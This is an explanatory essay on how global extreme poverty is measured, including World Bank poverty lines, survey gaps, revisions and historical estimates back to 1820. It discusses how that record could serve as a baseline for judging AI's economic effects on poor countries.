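# Long-run global poverty trends as a baseline for judging the social effects of AI

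## How the poverty record is used in arguments about AI

Two centuries ago most people lived in extreme poverty, roughly defined as lacking reliable access to enough food, clothing and shelter. Today about one person in ten does. The share has barely moved since about 2019, and economists disagree about how steep the earlier fall was and what caused it. Some writers use the long decline to predict that artificial intelligence will raise incomes in poor countries. Others use it as a baseline for judging, some years from now, whether AI did so, which may require a more reliable record than the prediction does.

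### Counting the poor

The World Bank, the international lender that compiles the global figures, counts people as extremely poor if they live below the international poverty line of $3.00 a day each, at 2021 prices. A family of five that consumes $14 worth of goods a day, including the food it grows, has $2.80 per person, so all five count as extremely poor. At $16 a day, none of them would.

The World Bank bases its $3-a-day poverty line on the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), staff converted these to a common currency, took the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it. The previous line was $2.15, and the revision, together with new price and survey data, added about 125 million people to the official count without anyone becoming poorer. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) estimates that a line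 raised only for inflation would have been $2.38, with about 540 million people below it in 2024 instead of 817 million. Anyone who compares a poverty figure published before June 2025 with one published afterwards, and attributes the difference to AI or anything else, is mostly measuring the change in the line.

To compare spending with the poverty line, statisticians convert local money to dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that makes a dollar buy roughly the same goods in every country, rather than at the market exchange rate. If a basket of goods costs $10 in the United States and 400 shillings in a poorer country, the PPP rate is 40 shillings to the dollar. If the market rate is 100 shillings to the dollar, a labourer who spends 120 shillings a day spends $1.20 at the market rate but $3.00 in the poverty statistics. Living costs are usually lower in poor countries, which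 the World Bank attributes to services that can't be traded across borders, such as haircuts.

Poor people spend far more on grain than on services such as haircuts. In a country where food is expensive, $3.00 a day may not cover a minimum diet, even if prices are low on average. Some researchers therefore prefer a basic-needs poverty line, set for each country from the local cost of a minimum diet, housing, clothing and fuel.

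The poverty rate is the share of a population living below a given poverty line, so it can fall while the number of poor people rises. One of the World Bank's poverty lines, $8.30 a day, is typical of upper-middle-income countries. About 3.7 billion people lived below it in 1990 and 3.8 billion in 2022. Over the same period, the world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8 billion, so the rate fell from roughly 70 per cent to just under 50. Both figures are correct, but people tend to quote the rate to show progress and the number to show failure.

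### The record as a prediction

The predictive argument is that poverty has fallen for two hundred years, mostly because of technology and the economic growth it made possible. On this view, AI is another such technology, so poverty will keep falling, perhaps faster. Part of the argument's appeal is that today's rich countries were very poor a few generations ago, and worse off than many poor countries are now, according to the historical estimates in *The Fight against Global Poverty*.

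In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes as a precedent the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 per cent a year late in the twentieth century. He thinks it plausible that AI advisers to finance ministries could match or beat that rate. The natural spread of AI-made technology might add another 10 percentage points. The resulting growth of 20 per cent a year, which Amodei calls a "dream scenario" and says is not the default, would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. But it would take about ten years, because the $2,000 a head that Amodei starts with would grow to only about $5,000 after five years and to about $12,400, roughly China's level, after ten.

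East Asia may be a limited precedent for the effects of AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, credits China's growth with 75 per cent of the fall in extreme poverty over forty years. If that is right, much of the recent record comes from one country and is weak evidence for a general law about technology. The East Asian economies also grew by employing large numbers of low-wage workers in export factories, and AI may do those workers' jobs. Amodei concedes this point for countries that have not yet industrialised and leaves the problem to economists and policymakers.

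The poverty record is also more useful for predicting the effects of some kinds of AI than others. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose definition appears in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, quantifies this as world output growing by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current pace. At 25 per cent, the world economy would double about every three years, compared with about every 25 years at present. Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones, is useful but nowhere near transformative. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) credits it with nearly a year of learning for as little as $5 a pupil. Over the last two centuries, many cheap, useful tools have spread to poor countries, but world output has never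 grown by 25 per cent a year, so history is a much better guide to the future of Rori than to the aftermath of transformative AI.

### The record as a yardstick

The other use of the record involves no forecast. The question is how many people escaped poverty, or fell into it, because of AI, and the answer is a subtraction:

*effect of AI = poverty observed in a given year − poverty in that year had there been no AI*

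Survey statisticians can estimate the first term, but nobody can observe the second, which is what would have happened without the cause under study. The baseline is the course of events that an analyst uses in place of this counterfactual.

One possible baseline is a past trend. Trend extrapolation carries a past rate of change forward as if its causes continued. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity and Planet Report 2026* (2026) extends the 2000–2013 decline in extreme poverty beyond 2013 at the same constant annual percentage rate. On that path, 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor in 2026 than the 811 million the Bank estimates. The report also contains a projection, which is a calculation from stated assumptions about growth, population and inequality. If every economy keeps to its 2010–19 growth rate, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than now.

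If AI spreads widely and the poverty count is 700 million in 2030, the choice of baseline determines whether AI appears to have done harm or good. The 2000–13 trend already stands at 568 million in 2026 and is still falling, so the 2030 count would be more than 130 million above it, and a critic may well blame AI. The growth projection ends above 811 million, so the same count would be more than 110 million below it, and AI would appear to have kept that many people out of poverty.

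Researchers can construct a counterfactual without using a trend. If they hand out a tool by lottery, they can treat the villages that lost the draw as the world without it, at least for that tool and those villages. Economists can also build a model economy and run it twice. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the grantmaker Rafael Proenca, does this for the developing countries outside China, first with AI's boost arriving immediately and then with it arriving ten years late. The difference is about $1.2 quadrillion. The baseline for that figure is a world where AI arrives sooner, and in Proenca's model the poor countries still end up far better off than they are today.

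Another problem with using a past trend to represent the world without AI is that the trend already includes the effects of earlier technologies. Poverty fell in 2000–13 while mobile phones were spreading through poor countries. Extending that decline into the 2020s and 2030s means assuming that something will contribute what phones did, and that may be AI. Anyone who predicts that AI will sustain the old decline, and then uses that decline as the baseline, will find that AI had no effect, however much it contributed.

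### Poverty can fall while the gap widens

Extreme poverty is an absolute measure, based on what a person can buy regardless of what others have, while the gap between countries is relative. Economists call it convergence when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones and the gap in average income narrows. The forum post *GDP per capita in 2050* gives the example of Estonia and Lithuania, which went from about a third of Japan's income per person to the same level in 27 years. The usual explanation is that poorer countries can copy what richer ones had to invent.

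Poverty and the income gap between countries can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical pair of countries, one rich and one poor, the poor country's average income starts just below the international poverty line.

| | Rich country, income per person | Poor country, income per person | Poor country, per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $50,000 | $1,000 | $2.74 | 50 |
| After 15 years, rich grows 8% a year, poor 4% | $158,600 | $1,800 | $4.93 | 88 |
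| After 15 years, rich grows 2% a year, poor 6% | $67,300 | $2,400 | $6.57 | 28 |
| After a slump, rich loses 20%, poor loses 10% | $40,000 | $900 | $2.47 | 44 |

In the second row, average income in the poor country rises well above the extreme poverty line while the country falls much further behind. In the slump, the gap narrows but the poor become poorer. In the third row, the ratio between the two countries' incomes narrows, but the difference in dollars still grows from $49,000 to about $64,900, so it matters whether "the gap" means the ratio or the difference. These figures are averages, and they don't show how income is distributed. If the growth went to the owners of a few firms, the average could pass $3.00 a day while most people stayed below it.

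Something like the outcome in the second row has happened before. Proenca notes that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, although the benefits of industrial technology did eventually reach the whole world. Proenca attributes this widening to the adoption lag, the years between a technology's productive use in the richest economies and its use in poorer ones. Proenca expects transformative AI to have a similar effect, because a ten-year delay leaves poorer economies only a little further behind when the leader is growing at 2 per cent, but much further behind when it is growing at 18 per cent.

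The gap would also hurt the poor. In a later essay, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Proenca argues that investors will move their money to fast-growing rich economies, making borrowing more expensive in poor ones, and that poor countries will find it harder to export. People there might have free chatbots and better medicines but still do the same badly paid work.

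### Three positions on the record

The World Bank is the most hopeful of the main parties. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI has thrown these economies "a lifeline", because cheap tools can bring scarce expertise in medicine, teaching and farming to millions. The Bank estimates that 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, against 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It says the benefits depend chiefly on electricity, internet access, skills and competent institutions, and warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries if governments neglect these. Gill's foreword to the full report adds that even the worst-case estimates put potential growth in developing economies above its average for the first half of the 2020s. That average is a weak benchmark,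 since the Bank calls these economies' current growth the weakest in three decades.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that AI will undo much of the progress against poverty. Poor countries mostly sell labour and natural resources, and AI is likely to reduce the need for both, while the profits go to a few dominant firms in a few countries. Income that goes to the owners of AI models, chips and data centres instead of workers is called AI rents. A government can tax winners to compensate losers within its own country, but no authority can do so across borders, so whole nations could end up worse off. In a shorter article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they say that the half-century of growth behind East Asia's rise looks like "a brief anomaly" in a long enough historical view.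 They wrote before ChatGPT existed, and they present this as a risk that policy could avert, with great uncertainty about how far AI will advance.

Jason Hickel, Michail Moatsos and Dylan Sullivan (2024) dispute the record in *New research on global poverty*. They use basic-needs lines instead of the World Bank's single threshold and find that the extreme poverty rate fell by less than six percentage points between 1980 and 2011, while the number of extremely poor people rose from 1.01 to 1.20 billion. David Hulme and Saumik Paul, of the University of Manchester, use newer data and find a rapid drop between 1990 and 2020. These findings conflict less directly than they seem to, because the first series omits the years after 2011. If Hickel and colleagues are right, the prediction's first premise is false, at least for recent decades. Even a modest fall in poverty during the AI years would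 then look like a break from a nearly flat trend.

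## What household surveys show since 1990

Nearly everything economists know about global poverty since 1990 comes from surveys in which national statistical offices interview a sample of households. The World Bank gathers the results in a public database, the Poverty and Inequality Platform, which holds more than 2,500 sets of results from 172 economies, according to the Bank's *Data Updates* (2026). The Bank's global count, 811 million extremely poor people in 2026, is partly measured and partly calculated. The calculated part is largest in recent years and in some of the poorest countries, the years and places that matter most for judging AI's social effects.

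### From the doorstep to the global count

The World Bank's *Behind the numbers*, by its economists Daniel Gerszon Mahler and Kimberly Bolch, describes how the Bank measures global poverty. Interviewers ask households what they earned, spent and consumed, and analysts combine the answers into one figure. That figure usually measures consumption in low- and middle-income countries and income in rich ones. Bank staff then use consumer price indices to adjust for inflation within each country and purchasing power parities (PPPs) to convert local currencies into dollars, and count the people living on less than $3.00 a day.

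Many countries go several years between surveys, so staff fill the gaps using national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. Suppose a country's last survey, in 2018, found a family living on $2.70 a head, and GDP per person has grown by 2 per cent a year since. Staff raise the family's consumption at the same rate, to $3.04 by 2024, and the family leaves the poverty count without being surveyed again. As Our World in Data explains, this method assumes that everyone's income in a country grows at the same rate, so inequality doesn't change after the last survey.

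That assumption would be wrong if most of the gain from AI went to a few owners, as Korinek and Stiglitz fear. The calculation would still credit every household with its share of the growth, so recorded poverty would fall until the next survey corrected the figure.

Some countries have no usable survey. Until September 2025 the World Bank assigned each of these countries the average poverty rate of its region. It now predicts their incomes from a few variables that are available almost everywhere. The new method covers 47 economies, which together have less than 3 per cent of the world's population. It raised the global poverty rate slightly, because countries without data tend to be poorer than their neighbours.

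World Bank staff use growth forecasts to extend the figures to the current year and the one before it, and call the result a nowcast. The latest nowcasts, for 2025 and 2026, are based on economic forecasts from June 2026 (World Bank, 2026), so the figure of 811 million is mostly a GDP forecast applied to older surveys. The latest year that the Bank treats as an estimate is 2024. A year qualifies only if surveys within three years of it cover more than half the world's population and more than half the population of low- and lower-middle-income countries. Surveys from before the pandemic count only towards years before 2020, and later surveys count only towards 2020 and later years.

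### The fall since 1990

In 1990 about 2.3 billion people, a little over four in ten, lived in extreme poverty, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page. By 2026 the number had fallen by about 1.5 billion and the rate had fallen to about one in ten, where it has stayed since 2019. Growth in East Asia and then South Asia drove most of the decline. Samuel Kofi Tetteh Baah and Christoph Lakner report in the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* that consumption grew by more than 6 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019 for most people in East Asia and the Pacific. In Sub-Saharan Africa poorer households gained faster than richer ones over the same years, but overall growth was modest. Between 2019 and 2025 the poorest there gained almost nothing, and in the Bank's region of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan their consumption fell.

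As many poor people in Asia rose above the extreme poverty line, extreme poverty became concentrated in Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa had 71 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, according to the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025). Nearly three-quarters of the extremely poor live in rural areas, and since 2022 most have lived in countries that the Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict, where surveys are hard to run.

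Baah and Lakner also find that the average extremely poor person consumed $1.80 a day in 1990 and $1.95 in 2026, while the world average rose from $13 to $22. The 15-cent rise understates the gains of people who were poor in 1990, because those who gained most left the group, and the 2026 average covers those who remained in it or fell into it.

The Bank also reports poverty at $4.20 a day, a line typical of lower-middle-income countries, and at $8.30, the upper-middle-income line. The Peruvian news site Crónica Viva (2026), summarising the Bank's latest report, says that since 2013 poverty has kept falling at its earlier pace at both of these lines, while the decline at $3.00 has stalled. Most people who have left extreme poverty since 2000 have risen only to between $3.00 and $8.30 a day, and 3.7 billion people still live below $8.30. In India, the largest example, only 2.6 per cent of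 people were extremely poor in 2023, but about 80 per cent lived below $8.30, according to the Hindustan Times' *Terms of Trade* (2026).

### Why the count rose by 125 million in June 2025

When the World Bank raised its international poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, it also adopted new price data, national poverty lines and household surveys. Some of these changes raised the count of people in poverty, and others lowered it.

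The new prices made the poor look better off. Price collectors found that living costs in low-income countries were lower than the World Bank had thought, so the same local spending converted into more dollars. The Bank estimated the increase at about 21 per cent in those countries, roughly twice American inflation over the period. The poverty line is also a local amount converted into dollars, so it had to rise too. The new prices alone would have raised it from $2.15 to $2.50.

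The other 50 cents came mostly from the national poverty lines of low-income countries. Several had improved their surveys, for instance by asking about food eaten outside the home, and so recorded more consumption. These countries base their poverty lines on what people eat and buy, so recording more consumption raises the lines. The Bank applies the resulting global line to every country, including those that still use older, less complete questionnaires. Its estimates for those countries probably overstate poverty, because their surveys leave out some of the consumption that is counted in the line.

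New survey data lowered the estimated number of people in poverty, mainly in India. Our World in Data estimates that the new survey data and new prices together raised the income at the top of the world's poorest tenth by 28 per cent, from $2.34 to $3.00 a day. But the poverty line rose by 40 per cent, so more people were counted as poor overall.

The net effect differed greatly by region. The World Bank (2025) published both sets of figures for 2022, the older set using a poverty line of $2.15 a day and the newer set using $3.00.

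| Region | Extremely poor, old data and line (millions) | Extremely poor, new data and line (millions) | New rate | Population covered by surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 448.0 | 558.8 | 45.5% | 48.8% |
| South Asia | 186.2 | 141.5 | 7.3% | 84.1% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 20.3 | 54.0 | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 26.1 | 37.1 | 8.5% | 66.7% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 22.6 | 33.6 | 5.2% | 90.0% |
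| Europe and Central Asia | 2.4 | 5.3 | 1.1% | 93.4% |
| Other high-income countries | 7.1 | 7.8 | 0.7% | 90.8% |
| World | 712.8 | 838.0 | 10.5% | 82.5% |

The revision lowered the number of people counted as extremely poor by 45 million in South Asia and raised it by 111 million in Sub-Saharan Africa. At the lower-middle-income line, which rose from $3.65 to $4.20, the count fell by 180 million, mainly because of India's new survey. At the upper-middle-income line, which rose from $6.85 to $8.30, the count increased by 258 million.

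The two previous changes to the poverty line, in 2015 and 2022, had much smaller effects. When the Bank moved from $1.25 to $1.90, its count of poor people for 2011 fell from 1,011 million to 987 million, as Bank economists reported in the World Economic Forum's *How should we measure global poverty?* (2015). The change from $1.90 to $2.15 made little difference in most countries, according to Development Initiatives' *Economic poverty trends*.

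The 2025 revision changed the trend in extreme poverty as well as its level, though the Bank says such revisions usually leave the trend mostly unaffected. It added 6 percentage points to the poverty rate for 1990 but only 1.5 points to the rate for 2022, largely because of China. This raised the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. A baseline that extends this decline forward is now steeper than one based on the earlier estimates, and sets a harder standard for AI to meet.

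### Revisions since then

The World Bank's poverty estimates kept changing after June 2025, even though the new line stayed fixed. In June its nowcast for 2025 was 9.9 per cent of the world's population, or about 808 million people, and by October it was 831 million. Nigeria accounted for much of the increase. The country had lacked a recent survey, and when one became available, the World Bank (2025) raised its estimate for Western and Central Africa from 32.8 to 35.7 per cent, which added 15.6 million poor people. The new method for countries without surveys added a smaller number.

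The estimate for a single year, 2024, shows how far such revisions go.

| Data release | Extremely poor in 2024 (millions) | Rate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 817 | 10.0% | New line, new prices and India's 2022–23 survey |
| September 2025 | 839 | 10.3% | Nigeria's survey and the new prediction method |
| March 2026 | 847 | 10.4% | Pakistan's survey |
| September 2026 | 824 | 10.1% | A new Indian survey in place of an extrapolation |

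The four estimates for the same population in the same year differ by up to 30 million people, while in the latest data the count falls by only about 13 million between 2024 and 2026. Comparing estimates published at different times can therefore confuse revisions with real changes in poverty. The estimate for 2025, published in October 2025, was 831 million, and the estimate for 2026, published a year later, was 811 million. Much of that 20 million fall comes from the Indian survey, so it overstates how many people escaped poverty in those twelve months.

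### Where the surveys are weakest

Survey coverage is thinnest where extreme poverty is most common. As of June 2025, surveys covered less than half of Sub-Saharan Africa's population for 2022. Nigeria's survey raised the region's coverage to 56.7 per cent for 2024, but a whole country counts as covered if it has one survey within three years. In 2025 the World Bank had no estimate for Afghanistan at its international poverty lines, and Pakistan's latest survey dated from 2018.

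Each new survey also lets staff check the extrapolations they had used to fill gaps in the data. New surveys in Nigeria and Pakistan raised the count of poor people, and the World Bank (2026) added 21 million to its estimate for Pakistan's region. India's new survey lowered the count. Three cases are too few to establish a bias, but they show that an extrapolation can be wrong by many millions in either direction.

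Mixing income and consumption surveys has little effect on the global estimate of extreme poverty, because almost all extremely poor people live in countries that measure consumption. Income surveys usually find more extreme poverty than consumption surveys do, since a household can have no income for a year and live on savings, but nobody can consume nothing. The World Bank has no way to adjust for this. But even if none of the 7.8 million people counted as poor in the "other high-income countries" group were actually poor, the global figure would fall by less than 1 per cent. The problem is larger for comparisons between rich and poor countries, including any estimate of how AI changes the gap between them.

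#### India's survey

India is a more serious problem because of its size. Its older surveys asked people what they had consumed over the previous 30 days. The newer ones ask about the past 7 days for perishable food, the past year for a few rare purchases and the past 30 days for everything else. The newer questions record more consumption, and therefore less poverty, probably because people forget some of the perishable food they ate over a month. The 2011–12 survey included both sets of questions, so the Bank could recalculate poverty for that year on the new basis and compare it with the newer surveys.

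On the Bank's revised series, extreme poverty in India fell from 27.1 per cent in 2011 to 2.6 per cent in 2023, as Outlook India (2026) reported. A paper co-written by the Indian economist Arvind Panagariya estimates a fall from 21.9 to 2.3 per cent over 12 years. It estimates that between 234 million and 421 million people left poverty, depending on the poverty line and method, according to Business Today's *India's extreme poverty fell to 2.3% from 21.9% in 12 years* (2026). The Center for Global Development's *India Has Reduced Poverty*, however, argues that the survey redesign makes the size of the decline uncertain and that other data point to a smaller one. The India Forum (2025) finds broad agreement that poverty fell between 2012 and the pandemic, but wide disagreement about how much.

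India published no official survey for those years. The government ran one in 2017–18 but withheld it, citing concerns about quality, which left what the Center for Global Development called a "gaping hole" in the global picture. The Wire's *World Bank report on India's incredible poverty reduction isn't credible* compares two estimates for 2019–20. Bhalla, Bhasin and Virmani scaled up the 2011–12 survey with national accounts and found just under 2 per cent of Indians poor. Sutirtha Sinha Roy and Roy van der Weide used a private company's household survey and found about 10 per cent.

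The gap between those two estimates, about 110 million people, shows the risk of using national accounts in place of surveys. GDP includes much that poor households never buy, and surveys tend to miss some of what rich households spend, so growth can differ considerably between the two sources. If GDP grows faster than the consumption of the poor, extrapolating from it will understate poverty in every extrapolated year.

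The same gap in survey data affects the claim that the global rate has not changed since 2019. In a chart note in its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the World Bank classes its 2019 value as a projection because surveys from around that year cover less than half the population of low- and lower-middle-income countries. India's missing survey is very likely the main reason for the low coverage. The claim therefore rests on comparing a projection with a nowcast. An error of 110 million in India alone would move the 2019 global rate by about 1.4 percentage points, enough to produce a modest fall or rise instead of no change.

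### Conclusions that survive these errors

The long-run fall in extreme poverty is well established. At constant purchasing power, more than a billion people have left extreme poverty since 1990 on both the old and new poverty lines, and even the most divergent estimates for India differ by fewer than 200 million people. The fall is much smaller on basic-needs poverty lines, at least up to 2011.

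The shift of poverty from South Asia to Sub-Saharan Africa is also robust to measurement error. The 2025 revision lowered the count of poor people in South Asia and raised it in Sub-Saharan Africa, and Nigeria's survey then raised the African count again. Only an error several times larger than any the new surveys have revealed would reverse the ranking of the two regions.

The slowdown after 2013 is also well established, although its exact shape is uncertain. It appears at both the $2.15 and the $3.00 poverty line. *Beyond the Headcount*, by Nguyen, Yonzan and colleagues, finds it in harmonised household surveys for 154 economies. The Bank puts the shortfall against the earlier trend at 243 million people, far more than any of the recent revisions. The United Nations Development Programme's poverty index gives some support, and it needs no price conversion because it counts people who lack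 things such as schooling, clean water and electricity. In October 2026 the index rose by 51.5 million to 1.2 billion people, its first rise since 2010 (The Straits Times, *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation*, 2026). The rise partly reflects population growth, and 33 countries reduced their rates, so the index is better evidence of stalled progress than of people becoming poorer.

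It is unknown whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen slightly since 2019, because the errors in the estimates are as large as the change. If AI lifted 20 million people out of extreme poverty over the next three years, ordinary revisions to the estimates could likewise hide the whole effect. An effect of 200 million would be hard to miss, but analysts would have to wait for new surveys to confirm it, which could take several years in the poorest countries.

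## Estimates of poverty back to 1820 and the dispute over them

Household surveys of income or consumption begin around 1980 in most countries. Every earlier poverty rate, including the one behind the familiar claim that most people were extremely poor in 1820, is calculated from other evidence, and economic historians disagree about how to do it. One part of the disagreement concerns estimates for China into the 1990s, and it affects whether global poverty fell a great deal or only a little between 1980 and 2011.

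### Poverty rates without surveys

The usual calculation needs a country's average income, the spread of incomes around that average, and a poverty line. Average income comes from historical national accounts, in which scholars piece GDP together from records of harvests, trade and wages. For the spread they often have only a Gini index, a number that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. To get from that number to a whole population, they assume that the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve. The share of people below the line is then

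*poverty rate = Φ( ln(z/m)/σ + σ/2 )*

where z is the poverty line, m is average income, σ is a measure of spread that depends only on the Gini index, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

Suppose a country's average income is $4.00 a day and its Gini index is 0.5, which makes σ about 0.95. At a poverty line of $3.00 a day, the formula gives a poverty rate of 57 per cent. If the Gini index were 0.4, the rate would be 49 per cent. If average income were $3.20 and the Gini index still 0.5, the rate would be 66 per cent. Errors of this size in either input are hard to rule out for 1820.

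François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson (2002) estimated extreme poverty for the whole world from 1820 to 1992 and put it at 84 per cent in 1820. In their figures, as quoted by the magazine Reason, average world income rose 7.6-fold over the period, but the income of the poorest fifth rose only a little more than threefold. Martin Ravallion, the economist behind the World Bank's original dollar-a-day line, wrote for VoxEU that theirs is the best single source for the years before surveys. He also joined their series to the Bank's survey figures in a chart, and Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) made a version of it famous.

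The World Bank has since extended its own $3.00 poverty series back to 1950, when about 60 per cent of the world was extremely poor, according to Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026). Mahler says the extension relies on "strong assumptions" about how national growth reaches the poor and is least certain for the early decades.

In reconstructions like these, poverty can fall only if GDP per person grows or inequality changes, so they are poor evidence that growth reduces poverty. Using two centuries of falling poverty to argue for the benefits of AI-driven growth means relying, for most of that period, on a link between growth and poverty that the historians assumed.

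### Pricing a minimum diet

In *Absolute Poverty* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen set out the method behind the basic-needs poverty lines in this dispute. He first calculates the least a person can spend on an adequate diet at local prices.

Allen uses linear programming to find the cheapest mix of goods that meets a set of minimum requirements. Suppose a person needs 2,100 calories and 50 grams of protein a day. Grain costs 40 cents a kilogram and beans cost $1.00. Both contain 3,500 calories per kilogram, but grain has 70 grams of protein and beans have 210. Eating 600 grams of grain provides enough calories but only 42 grams of protein. The cheapest adequate diet is about 540 grams of grain and 60 grams of beans, for about 28 cents. Allen's full version also requires fat, vitamins and minerals, and allows for clothing, fuel and three square metres of housing. In 2011 this basket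 cost $1.74 a day in Zimbabwe, $3.19 in Egypt and $4.02 in France, all at PPP.

*Global extreme poverty* (Moatsos, 2021), a chapter in an OECD history of living standards, extends the method to almost every country and back to 1820. Its food prices come from an inquiry that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, ran every October from 1924 to 2008. Because these records don't cover everything in Allen's basket, Moatsos calculated the cost of the cheapest source of calories, protein and fat. He then used ratios from Allen's work to scale this up twice, to allow for a better diet and for non-food needs. For years outside the inquiry, he adjusted each country's poverty line for changes in general consumer prices. He took incomes from World Bank surveys where available and otherwise estimated them with the bell-curve method.

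By this measure, 76 per cent of the world's people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10 per cent in 2018. The number of extremely poor people was almost the same in both years, 757 million and 764 million, because the world's population grew more than sevenfold. That number peaked at 2 billion in 1995. The number who were not extremely poor rose from about 240 million in 1820 to nearly 7 billion in 2018.

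Moatsos graded the quality of his estimates by region and year. A grade of 1 means an official statistical agency produced the data, and 4 means low-quality estimates from "a range of proxy information". The grades appear in brackets after the poverty rates.

| Region | 1820 | 1920 | 1950 | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 73% (4) | 38% (3) | 21% (2) | 0% (1) | 1% (1) |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 91% (4) | 63% (4) | 19% (4) | 1% (4) | 3% (1) |
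| North America and Australasia | 55% (4) | 3% (3) | 1% (2) | 1% (1) | 1% (1) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 85% (4) | 61% (4) | 45% (2) | 17% (1) | 8% (1) |
| Middle East and North Africa | 75% (4) | 55% (4) | 33% (2) | 7% (1) | 1% (1) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 91% (4) | 87% (4) | 70% (2) | 58% (1) | 41% (1) |
| East Asia | 78% (4) | 77% (4) | 82% (4) | 37% (4) | 17% (1) |
| South and Southeast Asia | 69% (4) | 62% (4) | 67% (2) | 47% (1) | 23% (1) |

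Every figure for 1820 has the lowest quality grade. Before 1884 Moatsos's price estimates cover only 23 per cent of the world's population, and he fills many of the gaps by assuming that prices in a country without data changed at the same pace as in others in its region. Japan is the reference for East Asia in the nineteenth century, and South Africa is almost the only one for sub-Saharan Africa.

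Moatsos and Allen price basic needs in the same way, yet they disagree about extreme poverty in the early nineteenth century. Moatsos estimates that 80 per cent of people in Britain and 65 per cent in India were extremely poor in 1820. Allen thinks England had eliminated extreme poverty by then, and he puts India's rate at 23 per cent in 1810, using consumption surveys the East India Company carried out in Bihar. Part of the gap comes from the poverty lines. Moatsos's line for nineteenth-century Britain is almost $5.00 a day, the highest of the countries he plots, while Allen requires less clothing and lighting before about 1840. Allen also takes incomes from tables of social classes drawn up at the time instead of from national accounts. Because a global rate for 1820 depends so heavily on such choices, it is a rough guess.

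### Wages, heights and deaths

Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, do not use historical GDP. They argue that GDP mostly counts what people sell and misses much of what they grow for themselves or gather from common land. If a landowner clears subsistence farms to plant cotton, GDP rises even though the farmers lose their food. India's GDP per person grew by 27 per cent between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions of people and life expectancy fell by a fifth. A poverty rate calculated from that GDP series would have fallen.

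Sullivan and Hickel use records of wages, adult male height and deaths since the sixteenth century. They find that in most of Europe, for most of the past 600 years, an unskilled urban labourer who worked 250 days a year could buy a subsistence basket for a family of four. That is hard to reconcile with Pinker's chart, which shows about nine people in ten as destitute before the nineteenth century.

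Pay fell during the sixteenth century, and in north-western Europe it didn't pass its fifteenth-century level until the 1880s. Europeans born in the 1850s were shorter than sixteenth-century Germans and Poles. Famine struck somewhere in Western Europe in 16 years of the fifteenth century and 61 years of the seventeenth. In Mexico in the 1520s, after the Spanish conquest, forced labourers received 3 per cent of a subsistence basket.

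Wage and height records are more direct evidence than reconstructed GDP, but they cover a narrow group of people. Most people then were farmers, while the wage records describe town labourers whose employers, such as monasteries and trading companies, kept accounts. The heights come largely from soldiers and prisoners. Sullivan and Hickel call the assumption that labourers worked 250 days a year arbitrary. Poverty can also be widespread when wages are above subsistence. In present-day countries where an unskilled labourer earns enough to buy between one and two subsistence baskets, 18 per cent of people on average are extremely poor. The wage records make an extreme poverty rate of 90 per cent before 1820 unlikely, but they don't establish the actual rate.

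Sullivan and Hickel accept that living standards eventually improved. They date the improvement from the 1880s in north-western Europe and from the middle of the twentieth century elsewhere, and they associate it with labour and anti-colonial movements. They disagree with the standard account of the period before 1950 about the starting point of the trend and who deserves credit for the improvement.

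### The years since 1980

Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan make a more damaging claim about recent decades without relying on historical GDP. They use only the years with both household surveys and food prices recorded by officials in each country at the time, roughly 1980 to 2008, and add Allen's estimate for 2011.

On this measure the rate was 23 per cent in 1980 and 21.2 per cent in 1990. It rose sharply in the 1990s, when many poor countries were freeing prices and cutting public provision, and fell in the 2000s. By 2011 it was about 17 per cent, but the fall since 1980 was too small to offset population growth, so the number of people in poverty rose. Their 2011 figure uses a different set of prices from the earlier years, which they acknowledge may affect the end of the series.

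In August 2025, two months after the World Bank adopted its new line, the same three scholars restated their case in *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?* At $3.00 a day the Bank's rate falls from 47 per cent in 1981 to about 10 per cent today, which contrasts more sharply than before with their own basic-needs series, which is unchanged and still ends in 2011. For later years they cite UN surveys in which the share of people without reliable access to food rose from 21 per cent in 2014 to 30 per cent in 2022, and they infer that poverty has probably fallen little, if at all. That inference is weak, because a measure that covers 30 per cent of humanity includes many people who can afford a minimum diet, and the United Nations Development Programme's index of deprivations did not rise between 2010 and 2026.

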